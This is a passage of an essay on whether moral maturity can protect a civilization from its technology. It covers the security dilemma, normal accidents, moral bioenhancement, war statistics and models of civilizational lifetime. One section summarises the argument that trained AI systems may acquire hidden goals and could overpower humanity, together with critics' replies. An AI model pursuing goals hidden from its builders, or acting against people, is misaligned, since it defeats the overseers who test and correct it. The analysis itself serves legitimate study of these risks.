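Both countries prefer unarmed peace even to being the only one with weapons. If A is certain that B won't arm, A should not arm either, because unarmed peace is worth 4 to A and being the only one armed is worth 3. If A is certain that B will arm, A should arm too, because A gets 2 if both are armed and 1 if only B is. With these numbers, A should stay unarmed only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

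But being caught unarmed may be much worse than that. Suppose it means conquest, so that its payoff is −7 instead of 1. Holding back is then the better choice for A only if A is more than 90 percent sure of B. (At exactly 90 percent, the average payoff is 2.9 either way, since holding back gives 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 7 and arming gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.) A government that is 80 percent sure of its neighbour's good faith will therefore arm. The neighbour reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, although neither is greedy or has miscalculated.

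If each country would most like to be the only one armed, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by arming whatever the other does, at least when they play only once. Formal models of AI races add a choice about how much safety to give up for speed. Jervis also points out that governments have a problem that the hunters don't, because leaders can't bind their successors. Even if a country trusts its neighbour's current government completely, it can't know who will govern there in ten years.

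Many of the remedies that Jervis discusses reduce the harm of trusting someone who turns out to be cheating. Inspectors can give early warning. Negotiators can divide one big bargain into many small ones, so neither side risks much at any step. Around 1960 some American analysts even argued that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, since a country that can survive a first blow doesn't have to react to every ambiguous sign of danger. In the example, such measures move the −7 back toward 1, and the certainty each side needs falls from 90 percent toward 50. Kant hoped trade would help, because he thought it could not coexist with war. Jervis is more doubtful, and notes that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

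### How much of the fear is in the mind

Defenders of the maturity claim can reply that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the danger they are in. Jervis provides examples that support this reply. In 1903 a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation which saw the NATO treaty as directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. He did not allow for a country that feared the alliance but had no plans to attack anyone. Jervis calls such mistakes failures of empathy. He thinks relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s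 partly because most American decision makers had come to accept that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack.

More recent work also suggests that fear doesn't simply follow danger. According to *The Damocles Delusion*, people who sense that their own country is powerful tend to see more threats, though one might expect them to feel safer. The evidence includes American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, in which a stronger sense of US power accompanied a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

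Compassion would help too. Jervis notes that cooperation benefits each side twice if each also takes satisfaction in the other's well-being. Suppose each country in the example gives the other's gains and losses half the weight of its own. Unarmed peace is then worth 6 to A, arming alone −0.5, mutual arming 3 and being caught unarmed −5.5. The certainty that A needs falls from 90 percent to about 57, so compassion helps nearly as much as the best inspectors could. Even a weight of one tenth lowers the required certainty to 81 percent. But half is an enormous weight to give a rival, and it is hard to think of a government that has ever given that much.

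People can also try to understand a rival and fail. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) divided 839 people in the United States into two groups. One group rated the harms they associated with either climate change or illegal immigration, and the other estimated how people worried about the issue would answer. Participants in the second group who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. Those who didn't were no more accurate than chance, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions made no significant difference. Nobody in this study had a reason to deceive anyone, so officials judging a hostile power face a harder task.

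Trying to understand an adversary can even make matters worse. Landau-Wells cites an experiment by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek with American and Chinese participants, in which taking the other side's perspective could lead to escalation or calm, depending on what people already believed about the adversary. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) similarly cautions US policymakers against treating empathy as the remedy for misjudging China. A government may also sympathize with the wrong person. Jervis argues that the British, partly because of how they thought the First World War had started, assumed that Hitler wanted only to settle limited and legitimate grievances, and so followed a policy that would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure.

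The early theorists disagreed about how far leaders could overcome their fear. Herbert Butterfield, who described nearly the same dilemma as Herz at about the same time, saw no prospect of statesmen escaping mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*. But Herz, who named the dilemma, also thought the most complete institutional remedy would require a change in people's beliefs and values. He wrote in 1942 that replacing nation-states with a world government would take "an ideological and spiritual revolution" (quoted in Akarinohon's *John H. Herz*).

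The reply about attitudes partly succeeds, because leaders who understand the dilemma and care somewhat about the other side need less reassurance before they disarm. But Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* traces the problem to an uncertainty that exists in all human relations, and private goodwill cannot remove that uncertainty.

### Accidents that nobody chose

On 28 March 1979 a water pump stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left those pumps' valves closed. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. The operators' indicator showed only that an electrical signal to close this valve had been sent, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. They were trying to protect the plant, but they thought the reactor contained too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back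 the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators can't see, so several small faults can add up to a failure nobody has a procedure for. Tight coupling means steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is happening before the failure spreads.

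Either feature alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but if one course goes wrong, the department usually has time to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly easy to follow. Perrow classed nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear weapons as having both features. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the way the systems are built, not because they happen often.

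Adding safety devices, an obvious remedy, can backfire because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need the freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one must immediately follow a set procedure.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews do very hazardous work with few serious accidents. They credited much of this safety to habits such as constant training, reporting one's own errors and letting a junior person stop an operation. Some of these habits look like the humility that spiritual traditions encourage. But the organisations drill them into ordinary recruits and back them up with spare equipment and people, so they don't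 depend on staff being better than average. Commercial flying has also become much safer since 1984, which suggests that Perrow was too pessimistic about what engineering and organisation can do. His theory also doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen, which is the important question for an existential risk.

A second answer is that a mature society could decide not to build such systems at all. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged that their possible catastrophes outweighed their benefits. Not building a system does prevent its accidents, and it takes character to turn down something useful. But caution isn't enough to choose well. A country that gives up nuclear power has to get its electricity elsewhere, and if it burns coal instead, the smoke will kill people even without an accident.

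### A good builder and a bad machine

The operators at Three Mile Island had a machine whose purpose was clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, think that a superintelligent AI's purpose would be unclear even to its builders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they conclude that such a system, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or why.

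Proponents begin with how developers make AI systems. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers little by little to produce output that scores better. This selects for how the system behaves during training, and many different inner drives could lead to the same behaviour. Those drives may lead to different behaviour later, when the system is more capable or its situation is new.

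Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left their descendants with a liking for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. They argue that an AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness in training. A system far more intelligent than people could pursue that aim at their expense, and people would have no second chance to correct it. On this argument, the builder's kindness makes no difference, because nothing in training copies it into the machine.

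The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a 2025 review that evolution is a poor guide to AI development. Natural selection acted only on environments that existed, whereas developers can test a model in many invented situations, correct the faults they find and study its inner workings. Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, argued in *More Was Possible* (2025) that humanity gets only one attempt at making AI safe if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden leap, and that the book does little to show that this will happen. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems.

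These are serious objections to the certainty in the book's title. They don't support the claim that maturity protects a society from its technology, because both critics expect safety to come from testing, correction and research. AI companies have already found unintended behaviour in their own models, so it is hard to dispute that a developer's good intentions don't automatically carry over to the model. Character still matters indirectly, because a developer who cares about other people is more likely to pay for the tests and to believe bad results.

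A cautious society could also refuse to build superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. This is the best reply a defender of the maturity claim has to their argument, but it raises the same problem that the two countries in the table face. Everyone able to build superintelligence would have to hold back, including people who don't believe it is dangerous, and each would want proof that the others were holding back too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor the computer chips that AI developers need.

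## The proposal to make people morally better by biomedical means

Moral teaching is slow, so a defender of the maturity claim may wonder whether drugs or genetic changes could work faster. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu called for research into this in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Moral enhancement means deliberately making people morally better by any means, including education. Persson and Savulescu call it moral bioenhancement when it acts directly on the brain or body. Most versions of the maturity claim don't specify whose morality would have to change, or how. Persson and Savulescu originally proposed that everyone should receive moral bioenhancement, although nobody had yet invented a treatment.

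### From a crowded street to "ultimate harm"

Persson and Savulescu (2011) begin their argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* by noting that most people who have a car and live in a city could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They explain this by the number of conditions that a life depends on. All of them must hold for it to continue, so removing any one ends it. They think the same is true of humanity. Someone could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call "ultimate harm", but nobody could guarantee that such life would last for ever.

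A few states acquired this power in the mid-twentieth century with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to acquire it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Among billions of people, a few will want to use it.

Persson and Savulescu argue in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017) that human morality evolved in small groups whose simple tools affected only their immediate surroundings. They list the habits of mind that remain from that time. People care most about close relatives and are almost indifferent to strangers. They care more about next week than about the next century. The suffering of one person in front of them can move them as much as the suffering of many, and they feel less responsible for what they allow than for what they do. Voters who support a climate treaty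 have to overcome all these habits at once.

Persson and Savulescu accept that education has improved people morally, but think it has done so far more slowly than technology has advanced. People can still learn about morality from the Buddha or Socrates, while the physics of that time is obsolete. They think the main problem is motivation, since people often know what is right but don't do it. They consider altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions, and argue that both have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to be alike in their sense of justice. Medicine might therefore strengthen them. In 2008 they conceded that existing treatments could do so only to a very small extent; a later section covers the trials run since then. They want biomedical methods to supplement education and institutions. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu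 (2024) still hold that moral enhancement, including the biomedical kind, is necessary to safeguard the future.

A treatment would have to do different things for different dangers. A modest rise in average altruism might change how people vote on climate policy, but to reduce the danger from an engineered virus, the treatment would have to reach the few people who might release one.

### Freedom, reason and error

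The bioethicist John Harris favours cognitive enhancement, the improvement of abilities such as memory and attention, but he rejects most of this argument. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) denies that harming is easier than helping. A gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in minutes in 2007, but in December 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, also took only minutes to help stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. Vaccination has saved as many people from smallpox as the disease killed. Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer has to be present when a threat arises, which is rare, while a killer can choose the time. Eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, and they argued that people could undo that work much faster by releasing a modified virus at major airports.

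Persson and Savulescu are right that individuals get the chance to do great harm more often than great good. But societies can reduce the attacker's advantage by preparing defences. In 2011 they cited Ebola as a disease for which no vaccine was practical for civilians, but regulators approved one in 2019.

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement threatens freedom, and that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made humans able to stand "though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that the objection fails whether or not free choices are determined by causes. If they are, a treatment only changes some of the causes, and treated people would act for the same reasons as good people do now. If they are not, no treatment can fully control them.

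This answer works for a drug that makes people more compassionate, but not for Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts and blocks decisions to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend even this machine, because it would leave people free in most matters and protect victims. But someone it stopped might keep the same murderous motives. The machine is therefore an extreme safeguard that would not morally enhance anyone, on a common definition discussed in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*.

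Harris also thinks that moral improvement comes from reason. Racism, for example, depends partly on false beliefs and careless generalisation, which evidence can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with reducing it greatly over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that such methods help, but they point out that Harris calls people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Better reasoning may not correct this weakness of will.

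Harris also has a more practical worry. In a 2013 debate in Belgrade, published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu 2015), he said that the available drugs might make people more willing to help someone who collapses in front of them but less aware of people in greater need elsewhere. He also accepted that there might be good reasons to make moral enhancement compulsory if it were safe and effective. His case therefore depends less on freedom than his use of Milton suggests, and more on doubt that the treatments will work.

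Even a perfect treatment for malice would not cure incompetence. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that error could become a greater threat than terror if dangerous technologies become widely accessible. Persson and Savulescu reply that they call moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. By 2024 they were themselves arguing that accidents tend to do harm, because a working system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. But if so, their first premise supports better engineering at least as much as better morals.

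### Research that adds to the danger

Developing moral bioenhancement requires much more research in biology, one of the sciences that Persson and Savulescu fear. Fenton (2010) describes this dilemma in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Continuing the research may arm people who want to destroy humanity, but ending it would prevent the discovery of the treatment that is supposed to stop them.

Fenton thinks the solution is to value science more highly. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, and they thought entering it would be almost crazy. Fenton objects that the gain looks small only to people who are already well off. People facing disease or crop failure have much more to gain, and slower science might leave humanity unable to deal with climate change. Her objection about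 poverty is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the benefits justify a risk of extinction, because extinction would kill the poor too.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to stop research. They suspect that technological progress has been harmful on balance since it first made ultimate harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly. But they see almost no chance of reversing it, so they want scientists to direct some of their work toward moral bioenhancement. The bioethicist Vojin Rakić, in *The current debate*, considers their defence against Fenton largely successful but says that it left this dilemma unanswered. He proposes developing cognitive and moral enhancement together, which would avoid having to choose between them, but the knowledge would still be dangerous during the work. The treatment could also be misused. Russell imagined in *Icarus* that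 physiologists would use such knowledge to make soldiers more ferocious, and nothing in the later debate rules that out.

The proposal is also circular on the human side, because imperfect people would have to decide to improve themselves. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, admit that they "do not see how to solve" this problem satisfactorily. Their partial answer is that someone who knows in a calm moment that they ought to fly less, but expects to give in when a trip comes up, could take a treatment beforehand. This would suit a person who already wants to be better, but not a terrorist with a laboratory, who has no such wish.

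The dilemma assumes that people can pursue moral and cognitive enhancement separately. Carter and Gordon dispute this in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They argue that improving someone's mind means more than adding knowledge. In one of their examples, a man called Derek memorises sports statistics until his relationships break down and he can't make everyday decisions. His mental life is going badly because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wicked person can't be wise. Moral emotions also include judgements. Being grateful, for example, involves thinking that somebody has done you a favour. On this view, it makes little sense to demand one kind of enhancement and forbid the other.

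Carter and Gordon have shown that the ideal forms of cognitive and moral enhancement overlap. But a pill that helped a malicious virologist concentrate would still be dangerous, even if it didn't count as cognitive enhancement in their full sense. They recognise that purely intellectual advances need care. Whatever a treatment is called, they suggest asking what it changes, how people will then treat one another, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely.

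### Who would have to take it

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. Harris pointed out that even treating everyone would reduce malevolence without eliminating it, and by Persson and Savulescu's own account a very small number of malevolent people is enough to cause a catastrophe.

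Rakić objects that compulsory treatment would take away a central part of being human, and so would itself be a kind of ultimate harm. Rakić and Ćirković (2016) therefore argue for voluntary treatment in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*. Gibson (2020) writes in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that Persson and Savulescu have also moved away from compulsion in later work, which makes the proposal more acceptable but leaves it without a way to stop the lone destroyer.

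Gibson proposes a way to protect society without making the treatment compulsory, based on treating bad behaviour as contagious. If each person who behaves badly would normally lead three others to do the same, and more than two-thirds of people took a treatment that made them resistant, each offender would influence fewer than one other person on average, and the behaviour would die out. This might work for corruption or mob violence, which spread from person to person, and it might leave fewer recruits for a violent sect. But herd immunity works by interrupting transmission, so it may not stop someone who plans a massacre alone, without following anyone else's example.

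Torres argues in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) that the treatment could make some malicious people more dangerous and others less so. More compassion could, for example, strengthen the resolve of someone who believes that life contains more misery than happiness and that a painless end would be a mercy. Persson and Savulescu came close to this reasoning in 2024, when they wrote that if certain catastrophes lay ahead, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly before they began. They weren't recommending extinction, but the passage shows how concern about suffering, combined with a bleak forecast, can count in favour of it. Torres concludes that society should either make moral bioenhancement compulsory or not offer it to the public at all.

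Compulsion also requires someone to decide what counts as better. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* stresses that people do not generally agree on what is right, good or virtuous. The same difficulty arises with newer proposals. Researchers are now reviewing the ethical arguments about psychedelic drugs as moral enhancers, and others have proposed AI systems that give moral advice. *Limitations of Computational Morality* warns that such an adviser may steer its users' judgement through ethical assumptions that neither the users nor the developers have noticed. This is close to Leo XIV's worry about a few people setting the morality of systems that everyone uses.

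### Water fleas and human rights

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell share the sense of urgency and don't object in principle to biomedical methods, but they think Persson and Savulescu misread how evolution shaped morality. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell argue that how hostile people become to outsiders depends on the conditions in which they develop.

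Buchanan and Powell compare hostility towards other groups to the protective armour that a water flea grows only if it detects traces of predators in the water. In people, the triggers are signs that once meant danger from other groups, such as attack, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Like armour, hostility has disadvantages. It prevents trade, marriage and alliances between groups, so people who could do without it in safe conditions would have had an advantage. Where life is secure, a society can develop an "inclusivist" morality, which values all human beings, and some animals, for their own sake and not for what they can offer. Buchanan and Powell call this morality a luxury good, because it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of their evolutionary past.

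Buchanan and Powell's evidence includes the abolition of slavery, the human rights movement and laws against cruelty to animals. If evolution had fixed altruism as a tool for competing with other groups, it would be hard to explain why people campaigned to free slaves on another continent. They also distinguish the reason a trait evolved from the causes that maintain it now. Whether teaching or law can change a trait depends on its present causes, so an origin in tribal conflict doesn't prove that a trait is rigid.

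Buchanan and Powell therefore propose that governments remove the triggers of hostility by reducing disease, poverty and physical insecurity. Governments can also write rules that make people treat foreigners and minorities as equals even when they feel no love for them. Buchanan and Powell say that the threat of punishment affects cooperation far more than oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have tested as a moral enhancer. They also fear that by strengthening altruism toward one's own group, such drugs might strengthen hostility toward others, because the two evolved together. They conclude that biomedical enhancement is unlikely to play a necessary or even a major role.

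### What security leaves unchanged

In their 2019 reply, Persson and Savulescu accept that safe conditions reduce hostility but argue that this alone produces only indifference. A group that stops fearing its neighbours may trade with them and still not care what happens to those with nothing to sell. They also think the water flea is a misleading model because human hostility is more like a dormant reaction than a suit of armour, and it can return, as it did in the genocides of the twentieth century. Buchanan and Powell agree that moral gains can erode if harsh conditions come back. Persson and Savulescu also address the fear that drugs would strengthen both altruism and hostility. They answer that altruism may have needed conflict to evolve but does not need it to last, and that moral reasoning can direct it more widely.

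Their 2017 paper points out that some favouritism has nothing to do with threats. Rulers promote their relatives even in the most luxurious courts, and people neglect future generations although nobody fears an attack from them. Making people more secure would therefore not make them care about future generations, who would lose most from extinction.

Persson and Savulescu also ask who would create the better institutions. Laws that require sacrifices for foreigners or for the future need voters who will support them, and only a few rich countries have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Madison made the same point about needing some virtue in the people, but Persson and Savulescu are more pessimistic about how much there is.

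The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Parliament accepted this cost on behalf of strangers without anyone's biology having changed. The case isn't a close match, since few Britons could vote at the time and campaigners could describe victims who already existed, whereas the victims of a future pandemic can't yet be identified. Still, it shows that ordinary human motives can sometimes sustain an expensive policy for distant people.

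Buchanan and Powell count changes in norms and laws, while Persson and Savulescu ask whether people have become kinder. Survival depends more on what people do than on why they do it, which favours Buchanan and Powell. But a weakness of their account is that wide moral concern, if it is a luxury, will be scarcest during shortages, disease or fear of attack, when governments are most likely to turn to dangerous weapons.

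Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, recommends pursuing both, because nobody knows whether traditional progress will be enough. He notes that abolition in the United States took a civil war, and suggests that a technology that helped defenders of slavery see slaves as equals might have prevented it. He doesn't explain why those defenders would have agreed to use it. Researching both makes sense as a hedge, but traditional progress has already changed laws across whole countries, and moral bioenhancement has not yet done anything comparable.

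### Whether war has declined

If institutions and wider sympathy have improved human conduct, the improvement should appear in the record of war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has declined over the centuries, partly because of government, trade, wider sympathy and reason. Persson and Savulescu quote his calculation that twentieth-century wars killed about 100 million people, but would have killed two billion if they had been as deadly, relative to population, as typical tribal warfare. The great powers have also avoided a world war since 1945.

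Very large wars are rare, so a long gap between them may be luck. Suppose such wars break out at random, once every 50 years on average. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without one would be about 20 percent, even if nothing about humanity had changed. The gap would have to reach about 150 years before the chance fell to 5 percent, the usual threshold for a statistically significant result.

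The computer scientist Aaron Clauset ran a much more careful version of this test in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). Using the sizes and starting dates of wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he built models in which the underlying risk of war never changes. These models often produced periods as violent as that of the two world wars, and others as peaceful as the one that followed. He calculated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

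Clauset's result doesn't rule out a real improvement, which could be too recent for his test to detect, and he said that his finding didn't diminish the importance of the long peace. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård found some support for Pinker using a different method in *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020). They looked for a point at which the whole distribution of battle deaths shifted, instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found evidence of a change for the better, most likely around 1950.

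The Peace Research Institute Oslo, in *Conflict Trends* (2025), counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. This is a count of conflicts rather than deaths, so it doesn't refute Pinker, but it makes peace harder to treat as a settled achievement.

Even if war has declined, the cause might be fear of nuclear weapons rather than any growth in sympathy. A decline in war also would not guarantee that the overall danger had fallen. If large wars became ten times rarer but the worst of them could kill a hundred times as many people, the expected number of deaths could still rise. Persson and Savulescu accept that the modern world may have fewer wars and outbreaks of violence, but they worry because a single outbreak could now end life on Earth.

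## Models of how long a civilization lasts

Thousands of people have never each had the power to end civilization, so the history of war can't show what would happen if they did. A model can at least show how the danger would depend on their number and character. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos built a very simple model to study whether civilizations on other planets destroy themselves soon after they learn to send signals between stars. In his model, a civilization ends when it can no longer send these signals, whether it has collapsed or gone extinct.

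The model has two numbers. E is the number of people, groups or states that each control a means of ending civilization. P is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. One actor gets through a year without doing so with a probability of 1 − P, and all E of them do with a probability of (1 − P)^E. Over y years, this becomes:

chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median lifetime is the time by which half of such civilizations would have ended. Setting the formula equal to one half gives a median of about 0.7 / (E × P) years when P is small.

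Sotos estimates that E, the number of people able to end civilization, is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. If P, the chance that each will do so in a given year, is 1 in 1,000, the median lifespan of the civilization is 0.7 / (2 × 0.001), or about 350 years. Nobody has measured P, so this figure only illustrates the formula.

To guess how large E might become, he counted the scientists who wrote about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more publications. He calls this a maximum because some people publish under more than one name, and he says far fewer engineer organisms. If all 180,000 could end civilization, a median lifespan of 1,000 years would require a P of about 4 in a billion. If they were only as restrained as the two leaders in the example, the median would be about a day and a half.

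King asked for moral growth in proportion to material power, and this model makes that proportion exact. When E rises from 2 to 180,000, P has to fall by a factor of 90,000 to keep the expected lifetime the same. Even a median lifetime of 1,000 years implies a 1 percent chance that the civilization ends within 15 years and a 5 percent chance that it ends within 74.

### What goes into the two numbers

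Maturity enters Sotos's model through P, but P covers every reason an actor might trigger the catastrophe, from greed and hatred to mental illness, incompetence and equipment that doesn't fail safely. If malice accounted for half of P and mistakes for the other half, removing all malice would only double the median lifetime.

Governments can reduce E by restricting access to technology, and researchers can reduce it by developing defences. An effective defence against one kind of attack removes from E everyone who relied on that attack. Since the model multiplies the two numbers, halving E has the same effect as halving P. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer the maturity claim or the safeguards claim, and the choice depends on which number people can reduce further. Sotos recommends building defences.

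The basic model also keeps E and P constant, which he considers unlikely in a real civilization. If E grows by 2 percent a year, a median lifetime of 1,000 years shrinks to about 150. He works out only this case, but the same method can be applied to steady moral progress, which would lower P. The two leaders in the example together pose a risk of 0.2 percent a year. If P fell by 1 percent a year while E stayed at 2, the chance that neither they nor their successors would ever end civilization would be about 82 percent. If P fell by only 0.1 percent a year, that chance would be about 14 percent. If E grew as fast as P fell, the yearly risk would stay the same and civilization would eventually end. Moral progress could therefore give lasting protection without making anyone perfect, but it would have to continue indefinitely and outpace the spread of the technology.

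The model also assumes that the actors behave independently. This fits lone attackers better than two nuclear powers in a security dilemma, whose chances of attacking rise and fall together. The model is therefore least reliable for E = 2, the only case that exists so far.

Sotos gives all actors the same P as well. In reality some would be far more dangerous than others, and when the probabilities are small, the overall risk depends on their total. A median lifespan of 1,000 years corresponds to a combined risk of about 0.0007 a year from the 180,000 experts. A single expert with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of ending civilization would exceed that total, even if the other 179,999 posed no risk. In the extreme case, one person acquires the skill in order to end civilization, so his P is 1 and nothing the others do can offset it.

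Finally, the model assumes that the first attempt always succeeds and always ends the civilization. Joshua Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, made a less drastic assumption, although he too argued that every space-faring species soon destroys itself. According to Sotos, Cooper assumed a population of 10 billion growing by 2 percent a year, in which each person has a 1-in-10-million chance per year of releasing something that kills half the population on average. Cooper found that the population would take 8,000 years, on average, to fall below 4,000, which he counted as extinction.

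With the same E and P, Sotos's formula gives a median of about six hours. The results differ almost entirely because the two models make different assumptions about what one attack does. Cooper's 8,000 years refers to humanity's survival, and its civilization would probably end much sooner. On these inputs, 10 billion people would initially carry out attacks at a rate of 1,000 a year, so the population would collapse almost at once. Births would balance the attacks only when a few hundred thousand people remained.

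### How many destroyers it takes

Sotos treats every danger as the same kind of event. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, distinguishes several kinds and considers how much changing what people want would help with each. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves out of its present condition, in which the police can't reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely.

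Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that a technology causing such devastation is extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as it is. Nobody knows which hypothesis is right, but if the friendly one is, humanity could survive without becoming any wiser.

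Bostrom calls changing what people want "preference modification". He finds it least promising against Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, would be enough to devastate it. His example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 percent.

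Halving the number of murderers should roughly halve the number of murders, but Bostrom is asking whether there would be enough destroyers to devastate civilization, and nobody knows how many that would take. A new technology that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of destroyers required could therefore be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, with no reason to think any of these much more likely than the others.

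He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but his figures are easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the number required lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Suppose also that the residual has 1,000 members, so that devastation is certain. If half of them give up, civilization is safe only if the number required lies between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers 0.30 of one power of ten, and the whole range covers three. The risk therefore falls by 0.30 / 3, or 10 percent. If the range covers six powers of ten, and the residual again starts at the top of it, the risk falls by 5 percent. Larger reductions in the residual work as follows:

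| Share of the residual that gives up | Fall in risk, range of three powers of ten | Fall in risk, range of six powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The result depends on the initial size of the residual. If only ten people wanted to destroy civilization, and the number needed to do it lay between 1 and 1,000, the initial risk would be one in three. Persuading five of them not to would cut that risk by 30 percent. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. That supports his low estimate if anybody can use the technology. But if only the 180,000 experts in Sotos's count can use it, the same rate implies about a one-in-six chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual.

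Bostrom makes an exception for a similar situation, in which a new technology is so hard to use for its first few years that only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can misuse it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then noticeably reduce the risk and allow time for other measures. Such screening requires a way to recognise dangerous people, but it doesn't require anyone to become morally better.

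Bostrom's estimate seems to conflict with Sotos's model, in which halving the number of would-be destroyers halves the yearly risk. The two agree better over a longer period. Halving a yearly risk of 10 percent still leaves the risk of catastrophe within a century above 99 percent, while halving a yearly risk of 0.01 percent cuts the century's risk from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. A given moral improvement therefore removes the largest share of the century's risk when the yearly risk is already low.

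### Two governments or eight billion people

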